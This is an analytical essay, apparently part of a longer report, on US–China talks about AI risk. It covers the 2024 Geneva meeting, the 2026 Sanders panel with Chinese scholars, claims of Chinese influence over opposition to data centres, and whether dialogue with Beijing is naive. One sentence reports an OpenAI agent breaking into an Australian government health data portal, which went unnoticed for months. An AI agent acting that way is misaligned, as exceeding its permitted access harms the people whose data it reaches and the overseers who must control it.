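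De la Bruyère and Picarsic wrote that cooperation should be "earned, not assumed", which sounds less absolute than Chang's refusal, but they didn't say how Beijing could earn it. They also thought that democracies with market economies should decide the world's AI rules, so it is hard to see what role China would have had even if it had earned cooperation.

### The briefing before Geneva

Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold a first meeting. On 10 May, senior American officials described the plan to reporters on condition of anonymity. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* said the officials seemed "at pains to lower expectations".

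One American official said that the two sides would exchange views on technical risks without seeking any particular result, and that Washington was "not looking to develop a joint statement". Officials also ruled out using the talks to promote technical collaboration or joint work on frontier research, and said that American technology protection policies, including the export controls on chips, were "not up for negotiation".

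The officials were less definite about what the meeting would cover. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) reported that they planned to discuss how the two countries define "risk" and "safety", which was a sensible place to start because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". They wouldn't say whether nuclear weapons would come up. Chinese election interference, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga had wanted Biden to press, was not formally on the agenda but might arise, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China*.

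US officials also defended the decision to meet. Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that one official complained that China's use of AI often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and said the talks would let Washington raise this directly. Another said that the two countries disagreed on many AI topics but that communication about critical risks "can make the world safer". An official quoted by Breaking Defense noted that Washington had already negotiated with Beijing over AI at Britain's safety summit in 2023 and over a UN resolution in March 2024. The Geneva meeting was new mainly because only the two governments would take part.

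### Fourteen May 2024

The delegations met for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American officials, who came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led officials from the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

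The two governments published separate summaries the next day. Both used the word "constructive", and neither mentioned the other side's complaint. The White House called the discussion candid and said the American side had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but gave no examples. In its summary, which appears in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), China recorded its protest against American restrictions on its AI industry and asked for the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology.

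*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. De la Bruyère and Picarsic had warned of this kind of effort to shape the rules. Chang's source had also correctly expected a complaint about semiconductors. But both sides left without an agreement, and neither summary records an American concession. The newsletter Geopolitechs described the outcome as "Very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome."

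### Were the promises an answer to the critics?

The limits American officials announced closely matched the hawks' objections. Chang feared an unenforceable agreement, but the officials weren't seeking any agreement. The meeting excluded technical collaboration, so it couldn't repeat the Westinghouse affair. Beijing could hardly use a show of concern about safety to get chips if the Americans refused to discuss selling them. The administration may have designed the meeting with its critics in mind.

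The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The officials at the briefing didn't mention domestic critics, and they had other audiences. They told reporters that they had consulted allies extensively and that the allies understood the "limited nature" of the dialogue. Beijing would also read the coverage, and a negotiator who wants to keep chips out of the talks has good reason to say so beforehand. The Biden administration had itself imposed the chip controls in October 2022 and tightened them a month before Woodside, so its officials had reason to protect them even if no Republican had objected to the talks.

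The promises also didn't answer Burack's objection. Officials can refuse to bargain over export controls in a meeting and still postpone new controls to keep the other side talking. In the days before the Geneva meeting, news outlets reported that the administration was considering new limits on Chinese access to advanced American models. This is some evidence that officials weren't postponing controls on AI, though they could consider limits without imposing them.

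The administration and its critics disagreed about whether China should help set international rules. One official told Breaking Defense and other reporters that Washington was competing with Beijing "to shape the rules of the road" but also wanted to see whether all countries could accept some of them. De la Bruyère and Picarsic wanted democracies to settle those rules without China.

### Little from Congress

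Statements about the Geneva talks by named members of Congress are hard to find. The Washington Times (2024) covered both Congress and Geneva in a story on 15 May 2024, the day Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues published a plan for AI legislation. It quotes legislators on domestic AI policy but none on the meeting with China. The members who had spoken of appeasement and zombies six months earlier were responding to a presidential summit with a banquet and photographs. The Geneva talks were between mid-level officials in a hotel, and the administration had said in advance that they would produce no immediate results.

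Some people outside Congress were sceptical without calling anyone naive. Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official who led the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue University, said of the Geneva talks that "it's not about the meeting" and that what mattered was advancing American strategic interests. A supporter of the talks could accept that standard for judging them.

By 2026 legislators had more to say. In May, Semafor quoted Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, who doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought an AI channel would probably lead to the theft of intellectual property. So the absence of similar quotations in 2024 probably reflects how little attention the talks received rather than approval of them.

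### Two conversations in one room

The published summaries were more polite than participants' later accounts. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, though officials had not sounded that hopeful at the briefing. The Chinese delegation dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

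Sullivan's own explanation to the newspaper was that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap", the same word Chang had used about China's interest in talking. He thought Xi and Wang Yi sincerely believed the two countries needed to cooperate but felt much less urgency than the Americans did. Chinese companies were focused on practical uses of AI, so extreme dangers such as loss of control seemed abstract to them.

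Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and spent a day across the table from the Chinese delegation in Geneva, was more suspicious. He doubted that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed to be. He said China was behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice, and advised the Trump administration to approach any new talks with "clear-eyed expectations". A China hawk would agree with most of his account. Neither he nor Sullivan told the newspaper that criticism at home had narrowed the American agenda. Chhabra and Center, who led the American delegation, don't appear in the newspaper's story.

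Supporters of talks have since criticised the Geneva meeting. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who organises Track II meetings with Chinese experts, wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) that it "failed to deliver meaningful progress". He explained that the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting "a mismatch" for the same reason. They also say it focused on military AI, which is hard to reconcile with the official accounts, since neither government's summary mentions military uses and the American delegation did not include the Defense Department.

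The contrast between technicians and diplomats is slightly overstated. China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator all sent people, and the internet regulator writes many of the country's rules for AI. The two leaders of the American delegation held policy jobs in national security and diplomacy. But China sent only about nine officials from six institutions, so it can't have had more than a few specialists from any one of them, and a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States was in charge. The delegations probably differed more in their instructions than in their expertise, since even an engineer from the industry ministry would protest about chips if ordered to.

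Singer doesn't conclude that Washington should have stayed away from the talks. He notes that the United States rejected a trade of "chips for safety" in 2024, and wants it to reject any such trade again. He thought a second attempt at talks had better prospects because Chinese researchers had begun to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both governments send senior officials together with technical experts. That would help if the Chinese delegation had misunderstood the purpose of the Geneva meeting. It would help less if Remler is right that the delegation understood the American concerns well enough and preferred to talk about chips.

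## Why was Senator Sanders attacked for inviting Chinese scholars in 2026?

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, held a public discussion at the Capitol on the evening of 29 April 2026. Two of his four guests were Chinese. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected before it began. Several members of Congress also attacked the event, although nobody there could decide anything and few members had commented on the Geneva talks two years earlier.

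Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described Sanders as breaking with both parties, which tend to treat AI as a race against China. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* called him the only prominent politician then seeking serious international cooperation on AI risk.

### What the Chinese guests said

The panel streamed live online for about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that unregulated AI was much more than 20 per cent likely to end civilisation. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, put the risk above 50 per cent if nobody acted. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute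 of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video from China.

Zeng agreed that the warnings weren't exaggerated. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he said nobody yet has a practical way to keep superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at every task) safe. He opposed giving AI any decision over nuclear weapons. But he was more hopeful than Krueger about the long run and thought future systems might learn compassion if people set them a better example.

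Xue said international efforts to govern AI were fragmented, and blamed geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. He called the idea of a US–China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could work together on safety standards and technical protocols. He also wanted them to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

When Sanders asked how China regulates AI, Xue said it writes rules quickly, revises them often and avoids heavy penalties unless the public is in clear danger. Xue conceded the system had weaknesses. Chinese rules also require AI models to censor political content, but Sanders didn't ask about this, and a critic could fairly complain that he didn't challenge a flattering account. Neither Chinese guest mentioned chips, export controls or American data centres.

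### How close were they to the Chinese government?

Xue and Zeng both advise the Chinese government. They sit on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which Xue chairs. Xue is also a Counsellor of the State Council, an advisory appointment to China's cabinet, as Sam Lyman pointed out in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). According to Fox News, Zeng has told TIME magazine that he is "highly involved in policymaking" through national committees.

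Fox News called the scholars "Chinese AI governance officials", which overstates their position, since neither runs a ministry or can commit one to anything. A hostile Washington Post editorial understated it by calling them "two Chinese academics". Sanders told the audience about the expert committee and that Xue was a senior fellow at Brookings, but he left out the State Council title.

Lyman also showed that both men had appeared in Chinese state media for years. In a 2022 article for China Daily, Zeng used Xi Jinping's slogan about "a shared future for mankind". In February 2025 the state broadcaster CGTN interviewed Xue and presented him as arguing that American chip restrictions had backfired. These appearances are a good reason to expect both men to stay close to the official line, and Xue's remarks about the race and about poorer countries did. But Lyman also wrote that Xue had repeated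 his case against export controls on Sanders's panel, and the transcript doesn't support this. Lyman also dated the CGTN interview to less than three months before the panel, but it took place fourteen months before.

The guests' government ties are a reason to discount some of what they say, but also much of the reason for inviting them, because a Chinese expert with no access to policymakers would be less useful, even if safer to invite. Critics who objected to Tsinghua itself would also have to object to its long-running dialogue with Brookings.

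### Which charge did each critic make?

Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made none of the usual charges against Sanders. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought they were overstated, and that questions about child safety and lost jobs deserved an answer. He thought Americans should settle those questions without partnering with the Chinese Communist Party, a view that doesn't imply Sanders was naive about Beijing.

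In a statement carried in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers*, Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and compared it to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president. He also argued that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, complained that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table". He noted that Beijing had just blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

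Both men came close to accusing Sanders of appeasement, because they described him as handing a rival influence over American rules. Harrigan made a fair point about reciprocity when he brought up Manus. But guests on a senator's panel don't set rules, and Sanders had no authority to give them a part in it.

The Post's editorial board came closest to calling Sanders naive, with the headline "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called the panel "crazy" and cited Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property, according to Fox's *McCormick calls Sanders AI cooperation with China crazy*. Theft is a much weaker objection to a video call that anyone could watch than to joint laboratory work, where it is a serious worry.

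Butler made the most direct useful-idiot charge in *Bernie the Dupe*, his Wall Street Journal opinion newsletter comparing Sanders to Henry Wallace. Its subtitle calls Sanders "China's useful AI idiot". Butler argued that Beijing uses its best technology to repress minorities, that the Soviets often broke arms agreements, and that only American strength made them comply. He concluded that nobody should trust China's Communist Party, and said that trusting it is "exactly what Mr. Sanders advocates".

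At the panel, Sanders argued instead that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had both seen that nuclear war would be bad for their own countries, and that losing control of AI would be bad for China too. Tegmark said outright that shared danger can make countries cooperate "even if they don't trust each other at all". Butler's evidence about broken agreements is a stronger objection to what Sanders asked for later. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, on 11 May, Sanders urged Trump and Xi to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, but he didn't explain how anyone would check that China was complying.

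Butler offered no evidence that Chinese contacts had changed Sanders's position, and the dates suggest that they had not. Stoll writes in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* that Sanders had proposed a halt to AI construction in December 2025, more than four months before the panel.

Other critics questioned Sanders's loyalty, usually by hinting. Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called him a threat to national security, according to Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat*. Crawford may not have meant disloyalty, since a politician can endanger security through bad judgement alone. Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to Trump, was less ambiguous. He said in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026) that one might wonder "whose side he's really on". Joe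 Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, told readers of Stoll's article that it was hard to tell whether the American left was on China's side or just naive. He offered no evidence for either explanation. One reader, commenting beneath Butler's column, called Sanders "a traitor not a dupe".

Sanders answered his critics before the panel began. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Within weeks, Bessent himself was preparing official AI talks with Beijing.

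### The moratorium was a separate quarrel

Sanders's opponents had already been attacking him for a month over data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. On 25 March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a bill to ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed broader rules. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a Democrat, called it "idiocy" and warned that it would help China. Another Democrat, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, called it "China First". The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, predicted that it would lead to rationed access to digital services.

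These objections are stronger than the ones to the guest list. The freeze would bind Americans and leave China free to build, so someone who believes AI leadership matters has an obvious reason to oppose it, whoever Sanders invites to the Capitol. People can also reject the freeze and still favour talks. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which makes the case for AI safety to conservative audiences, called the Communist Party an adversary and said Washington should talk to it about AI "from a position of strength".

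Many critics treated the Chinese guests and the moratorium as one issue. Grogan moved from the guests to the moratorium and then to foreign money, and found Sanders's "coziness with China" especially worrying because twelve groups opposed to data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. He didn't name the donors' countries. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which opposed the moratorium, the donors were mostly Swiss, British and Danish.

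The two proposals are connected. Companies that can't build in America can build abroad, so a national freeze would do little unless other countries joined in. A supporter of the moratorium therefore has reason to want an agreement with China even without prompting from Beijing, so the connection doesn't support Grogan's argument.

### Who spreads the charge, and what do they gain?

Part of the criticism came from people with money at stake. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on friendly candidates. Lonsdale is also a backer. The network includes a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network promised to oppose both policies that "enable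 China to gain global AI superiority" and the people who support them.

Two months later the super PAC's organisers launched an offshoot, Build American AI, to run advertisements promoting the industry's legislative aims, mainly federal rather than state regulation. It is a non-profit and doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

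In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was behind a campaign that paid influencers "to spread pro-AI messaging and stoke fears about China", as quoted by Domino Theory. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) summarizes the report at greater length. It says that influencers were offered about $5,000 for a TikTok video and that some didn't reveal who was paying them. It also quotes a sample script in which a parent worries that China will get her children's data. People's Daily is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper and had good reason to welcome the story.

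Neither account connects the paid influencers to the attacks on Sanders, but Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, joined those attacks. Robert Wright, who writes the newsletter NonZero, collected Leamer's posts that week. Leamer wrote that Sanders had let "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations" take part in an "anti innovation party", and he shared someone else's post accusing a senator of "endorsing America's surrender to China".

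Wright argued that this kind of talk benefits the industry by discouraging international agreements that could slow AI down. He said it also discourages domestic regulation, because any rule that delays an American company starts to look like a gift to Beijing. Tegmark had told him that American companies avoid regulation most easily by saying "But China!"

Wright also asked whether "McCarthyism" was too strong a word. He conceded that Leamer was no Joseph McCarthy and hadn't tried to get anyone fired for their ideology. He didn't expect anything like the Hollywood blacklists either, since Americans fear China less than they once feared Soviet communism. But he thought groundlessly hinting that people are helping an enemy damages democratic debate and could make Americans of Chinese ancestry in the technology industry afraid to speak about AI.

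The comparison fits some of Leamer's material better than the rest. His own post was sneering but had some basis, since Tsinghua is a state university under party control. The accusation of "surrender" had no such basis, because nobody at the panel proposed surrendering.

A financial motive is a reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true. Sanders himself relied too much on motive when the Post's editorial board attacked what it called his "worst idea yet". He replied that the newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics, according to Common Dreams. Bezos's spending is relevant, but it doesn't rebut the editorial's arguments.

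Many of the critics had no such stake. Crawford wanted tighter limits on sales to China, which would make American chipmakers lose customers. A week before the panel, Crawford and Mast (2026), in *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, called for an end to Beijing's access to American technology. Warner represents Virginia, the state with the most data centres, but the share of Virginians who supported new ones had fallen from 69 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in April 2026. His "idiocy" remark was therefore unlikely to be popular with voters.

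### From one panel to a "psyop"

At first, the accusation was that wealthy Americans were secretly backing AI safety advocates. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public dislike of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. In 2026 accusers named China as the hidden backer instead, and they accused local opponents of data centres as well as AI safety advocates.

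On the day of the Sanders panel, the Washington Free Beacon reported that Chinese, Russian and Iranian state outlets were running stories about the electricity that American data centres use. Lyman's report followed on 18 May. He had been Bessent's chief speechwriter, and before that had worked for a company that builds AI infrastructure. He called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign", and identified three sources of foreign influence:

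- **State media:** Chinese outlets warn Americans about the cost of data centres while Beijing pays up to half the energy bills of its own.
- **Neville Roy Singham:** This American businessman, who lives in Shanghai, funds left-wing groups that oppose American chip controls. The anti-war organisation CodePink, which his wife co-founded, also campaigns against data centres.
- **European donors:** Foundations linked to the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the British billionaire Alan Parker fund groups that signed a letter demanding a national moratorium.

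Most of this concerns public activity, and some of it is well documented. In 2023, The New York Times traced Singham's network and its alignment with Chinese government positions. But Lyman didn't show that anyone in the network, or in Beijing, was involved in Sanders's bill or his guest list. He thought it suspicious that the bill appeared 107 days after the letter and resembled it. Campaign groups write such letters to get legislators to do what they ask, and Sanders was openly backing the proposal of one of the organisers, Food and Water Watch.

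Lyman also overstated his evidence about money. He concluded that Indian authorities had "judicially identified" the Chinese government as the source of Singham's payments in India, but the document he cited was a police chargesheet, which is an accusation. He left open whether his three sources coordinated, and acknowledged that no group in Singham's network had been charged under the foreign agents law. According to Raw Story's *'Gaslighting 101'*, CodePink called the allegation that it speaks for Beijing "false and defamatory", and Lyman accepted that Americans had serious concerns about data centres.

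Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee still cited his report on 4 June when they asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against American AI, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. Asked about the theory the same day, Trump rejected it and said that "they do things to us, and we do things to them", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026).

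By late August, "psyop" had become the fashionable word. It is short for "psychological operation", a military term for trying to influence an opponent's beliefs. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the argument over data centres "a documented psyop". Kaur reports in *To Silicon Valley, anything could be a ‘psyop’* that he posted a flow chart based on the Bitcoin Policy Institute's work. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told Kaur that people now use the word as shorthand for information they don't trust.

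Trump had changed his tone too. On 31 August, nine weeks before the midterm elections, he wrote that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centres, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’*. According to Siegel, he alleged in September "a SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. Even then, he was claiming that China benefited from the opposition, which is much easier to believe than that China was directing it.

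Sacks went further that month and took China's lack of "doomer" groups demanding a pause as a sign that someone had manufactured the American ones. Elon Musk called a former Anthropic employee's widely read resignation post a psyop. A simpler explanation for the lack of such groups in China is that the Communist Party tolerates little independent campaigning on any subject. Zeng had also told Sanders's audience that he and Xue supported a statement against building superintelligence, so some people in China do share the worry.

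### What is the evidence for Chinese influence?

Some covert activity did take place. In June, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that had posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write posts about data centres and rising electricity bills. It concluded that a private Chinese firm working for provincial governments had probably run them. On 27 August, the social network X announced that it had found some 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted about American AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Edward Owen, formerly of the Heritage Foundation, had such material in mind when writing in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (2026) that party-linked actors had "aggressively amplified" opponents of data centres.

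Almost nobody seems to have listened to the Chinese accounts. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such campaigns, said in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story, that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign the accounts had influenced it. OpenAI needs data centres as much as any company, so it would have gained from finding that they had.

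X disclosed far less about its accounts. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, reconstructed part of their activity and found essentially no audience, according to Renée DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. DiResta, who spent years analysing such networks at Stanford, warned against confusing effort with impact. She recalled six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the 2022 midterms with 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 received no likes. She thought X was right to act, but objected to politicians exaggerating 200 accounts into 200,000.

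Secret payments to American activists would be harder to detect, and Linvill said he couldn't rule them out, but the people who alleged them produced no evidence. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor who was planning a data centre in Utah roughly twice the size of Manhattan, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. Staff at one said he had alleged that it received millions, but its tax filings, which NPR checked, showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in each of the previous ten years. O'Leary later cut the project to a quarter of its planned size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

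Opposition on this scale doesn't need a foreign explanation. A Gallup poll found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, and people go to council meetings to say so. Even some who regret the opposition doubt that Beijing had much to do with it. Masley, in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, blames Americans' own hostility to building and energy use, which went unnoticed while the country was building little. Ryan Fedasiuk of the conservative American Enterprise Institute warned that telling hundreds of millions of people that the Communist Party had paid for their opinions was "not a winning political message".

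The evidence therefore resembles what investigators found about the nuclear freeze in the 1980s, where the foreign meddling was real but Americans had built the movement themselves. It has even less bearing on Sanders's panel, because fake accounts complaining about electricity bills are not evidence of why a senator invited two scholars to discuss superintelligence.

### The same accusation from Beijing

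Chinese state media make a similar charge against Americans. The People's Daily Online article cited the payments to influencers to argue that Washington was "hyping" a Chinese AI threat "from top to bottom". It presented the campaign as an extension of American intelligence assessments and congressional hearings, but did not show that any official had worked with the marketing firm. In September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Global Times alleged a hidden plan to hold back China's industry, and the Chinese foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering".

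An American who wants AI to slow down can be accused in Washington of being a Chinese asset and in Beijing of trying to contain China. Siegel cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who observed that people in each country may recognise their own debate as a jumble of conflicting views, yet see the other country's as a conspiracy.

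## Is it naive to talk to China about AI risk?

Critics who call it naive to talk to China about AI risk say that Beijing breaks agreements, ignores crisis lines, uses safety talks to ask for chips, means something different by "safety", and enters talks to gain time or information. Each of these claims has some truth to it, but how much they count against talking depends on what the talks are meant to achieve.

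### The 2015 cyber pledge

In September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. In a September 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, called the pledge short-lived and unenforceable. The pledge banned theft with commercial intent but not ordinary spying, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

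The pledge's record is slightly better than critics suggest. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, though the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of violating it. Xi made the pledge while the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking, so pressure may have helped to obtain it but didn't secure lasting compliance.

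In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire extends the complaint to arms control. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He writes that China rarely accepts real limits on its weapons and has a poor record of keeping those it does. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and some think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

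This is a good reason to give little weight to a Chinese promise, but a meeting doesn't have to produce one. MacCarthy and Schonander want officials to exchange information about testing and reducing risks without making either country's conduct depend on the other's. They call this approach "parallel," a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. China couldn't break such an arrangement because it wouldn't have promised anything, but the drawback is that it wouldn't have to do anything either.

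Supporters of more ambitious talks base their case on Beijing's self-interest. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that an AI system causing chaos across China would threaten its rule. The paper says the Party probably worries most about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. That is a guess about what Chinese leaders believe, although it fits Xi's repeated calls to keep AI under human control.

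### The unanswered call

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese spy balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese side wouldn't take the call. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the "proper atmosphere". Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way during a politically sensitive incident.

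The precedent bodes badly for the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026. But Austin wanted a conversation, which required a willing counterpart. A warning that a malfunctioning American system has got into a Chinese power company's network would be useful to Beijing even if nobody there replied. Getting warnings from Beijing is harder. Washington can't make Beijing report its own accidents, and the Chinese government, which withheld information early in the COVID-19 pandemic, might well do so again.

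American companies can also be slow to notice and report AI incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government health data portal. OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia, an American ally, on 10 September, according to the Chinese state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (Chen, 2026). An alert channel with China would depend on companies spotting incidents quickly, whatever the two governments intended.

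On the same broadcast, Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said he understood the channel was already running. Six weeks later, EconoTimes noted that public statements still did not explain what would happen after an alert.

The Center for American Progress acknowledges that hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a mixed history but still wants one for AI. That is reasonable, because an unanswered hotline leaves the United States roughly where it would have been without one. A hotline becomes dangerous if American officials rely on it, for instance by delaying a defensive measure while they wait for Beijing to explain itself.

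### Chips for safety

McGuire believes Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He points to Geneva, where the Chinese delegation complained about export controls. In the spring of 2026 he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power that year as American firms. If those figures are right, American chips are far more valuable to China than anything it could learn about safety.

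But the Chinese delegation obtained no chips in Geneva. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American officials also kept chip controls out of the first session in September 2026. The most important recent loosening of those controls came from outside the official AI dialogue, which had been dormant for more than a year when Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne.

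But AI and trade may be hard to keep apart. Bessent runs both sets of talks, and China described the September session as part of a round of trade consultations. An official who wants a tariff deal may be reluctant to refuse too much in the AI talks. A hawk worried about a trade of chips for safety should probably watch the trade talks more closely than the AI talks, since both governments expect to bargain there.

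### What each side means by "safety"

In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and for preventing "malicious use". Kimmel warns that Americans may hear a promise to protect users, while Chinese officials may mean protecting their own technology industry and national security from foreigners. "Misuse" can also be understood differently by each side. The American delegation in Geneva used it for things it said China was doing. In September 2026 Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese summary reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

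"Loss of control" is no clearer. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found many definitions of it in China. Before the September talks, Chinese state television asked Washington to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The institute proposed that the two governments start with a narrow definition of a genuine security threat. Beijing might then describe whatever it wants to keep doing as competition, as a hawk could object, but Washington would at least learn how Beijing distinguishes the two.

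The differences matter most when leaders announce that they agree. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military operations. According to the Chinese summary reported by the state news agency Xinhua (Yang and Wang, 2026, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, but the summary mentions no military pledge. Xi may have made one privately, but Washington would have trouble holding Beijing to a pledge that only Bessent has described.

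The two governments can match their wording when they want to. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September statements on the dialogue and the incident channel. The statements are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

### Time and information

Long negotiations favour whichever side prefers the status quo, and the hawks Kimmel describes think that side is usually China. He accepts that either government may want talks that achieve nothing. Announcing an AI dialogue in the closing document makes a summit that achieved little look better, and a government can use the talks as an excuse for not agreeing to anything binding.

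Stalling does harm only if Washington would otherwise have acted, and the talks don't seem to have held it back much in the autumn of 2026. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". Trump said at that month's summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Commerce Department then tightened chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Officials may have delayed some other measure because of the talks, but critics would need to say which one.

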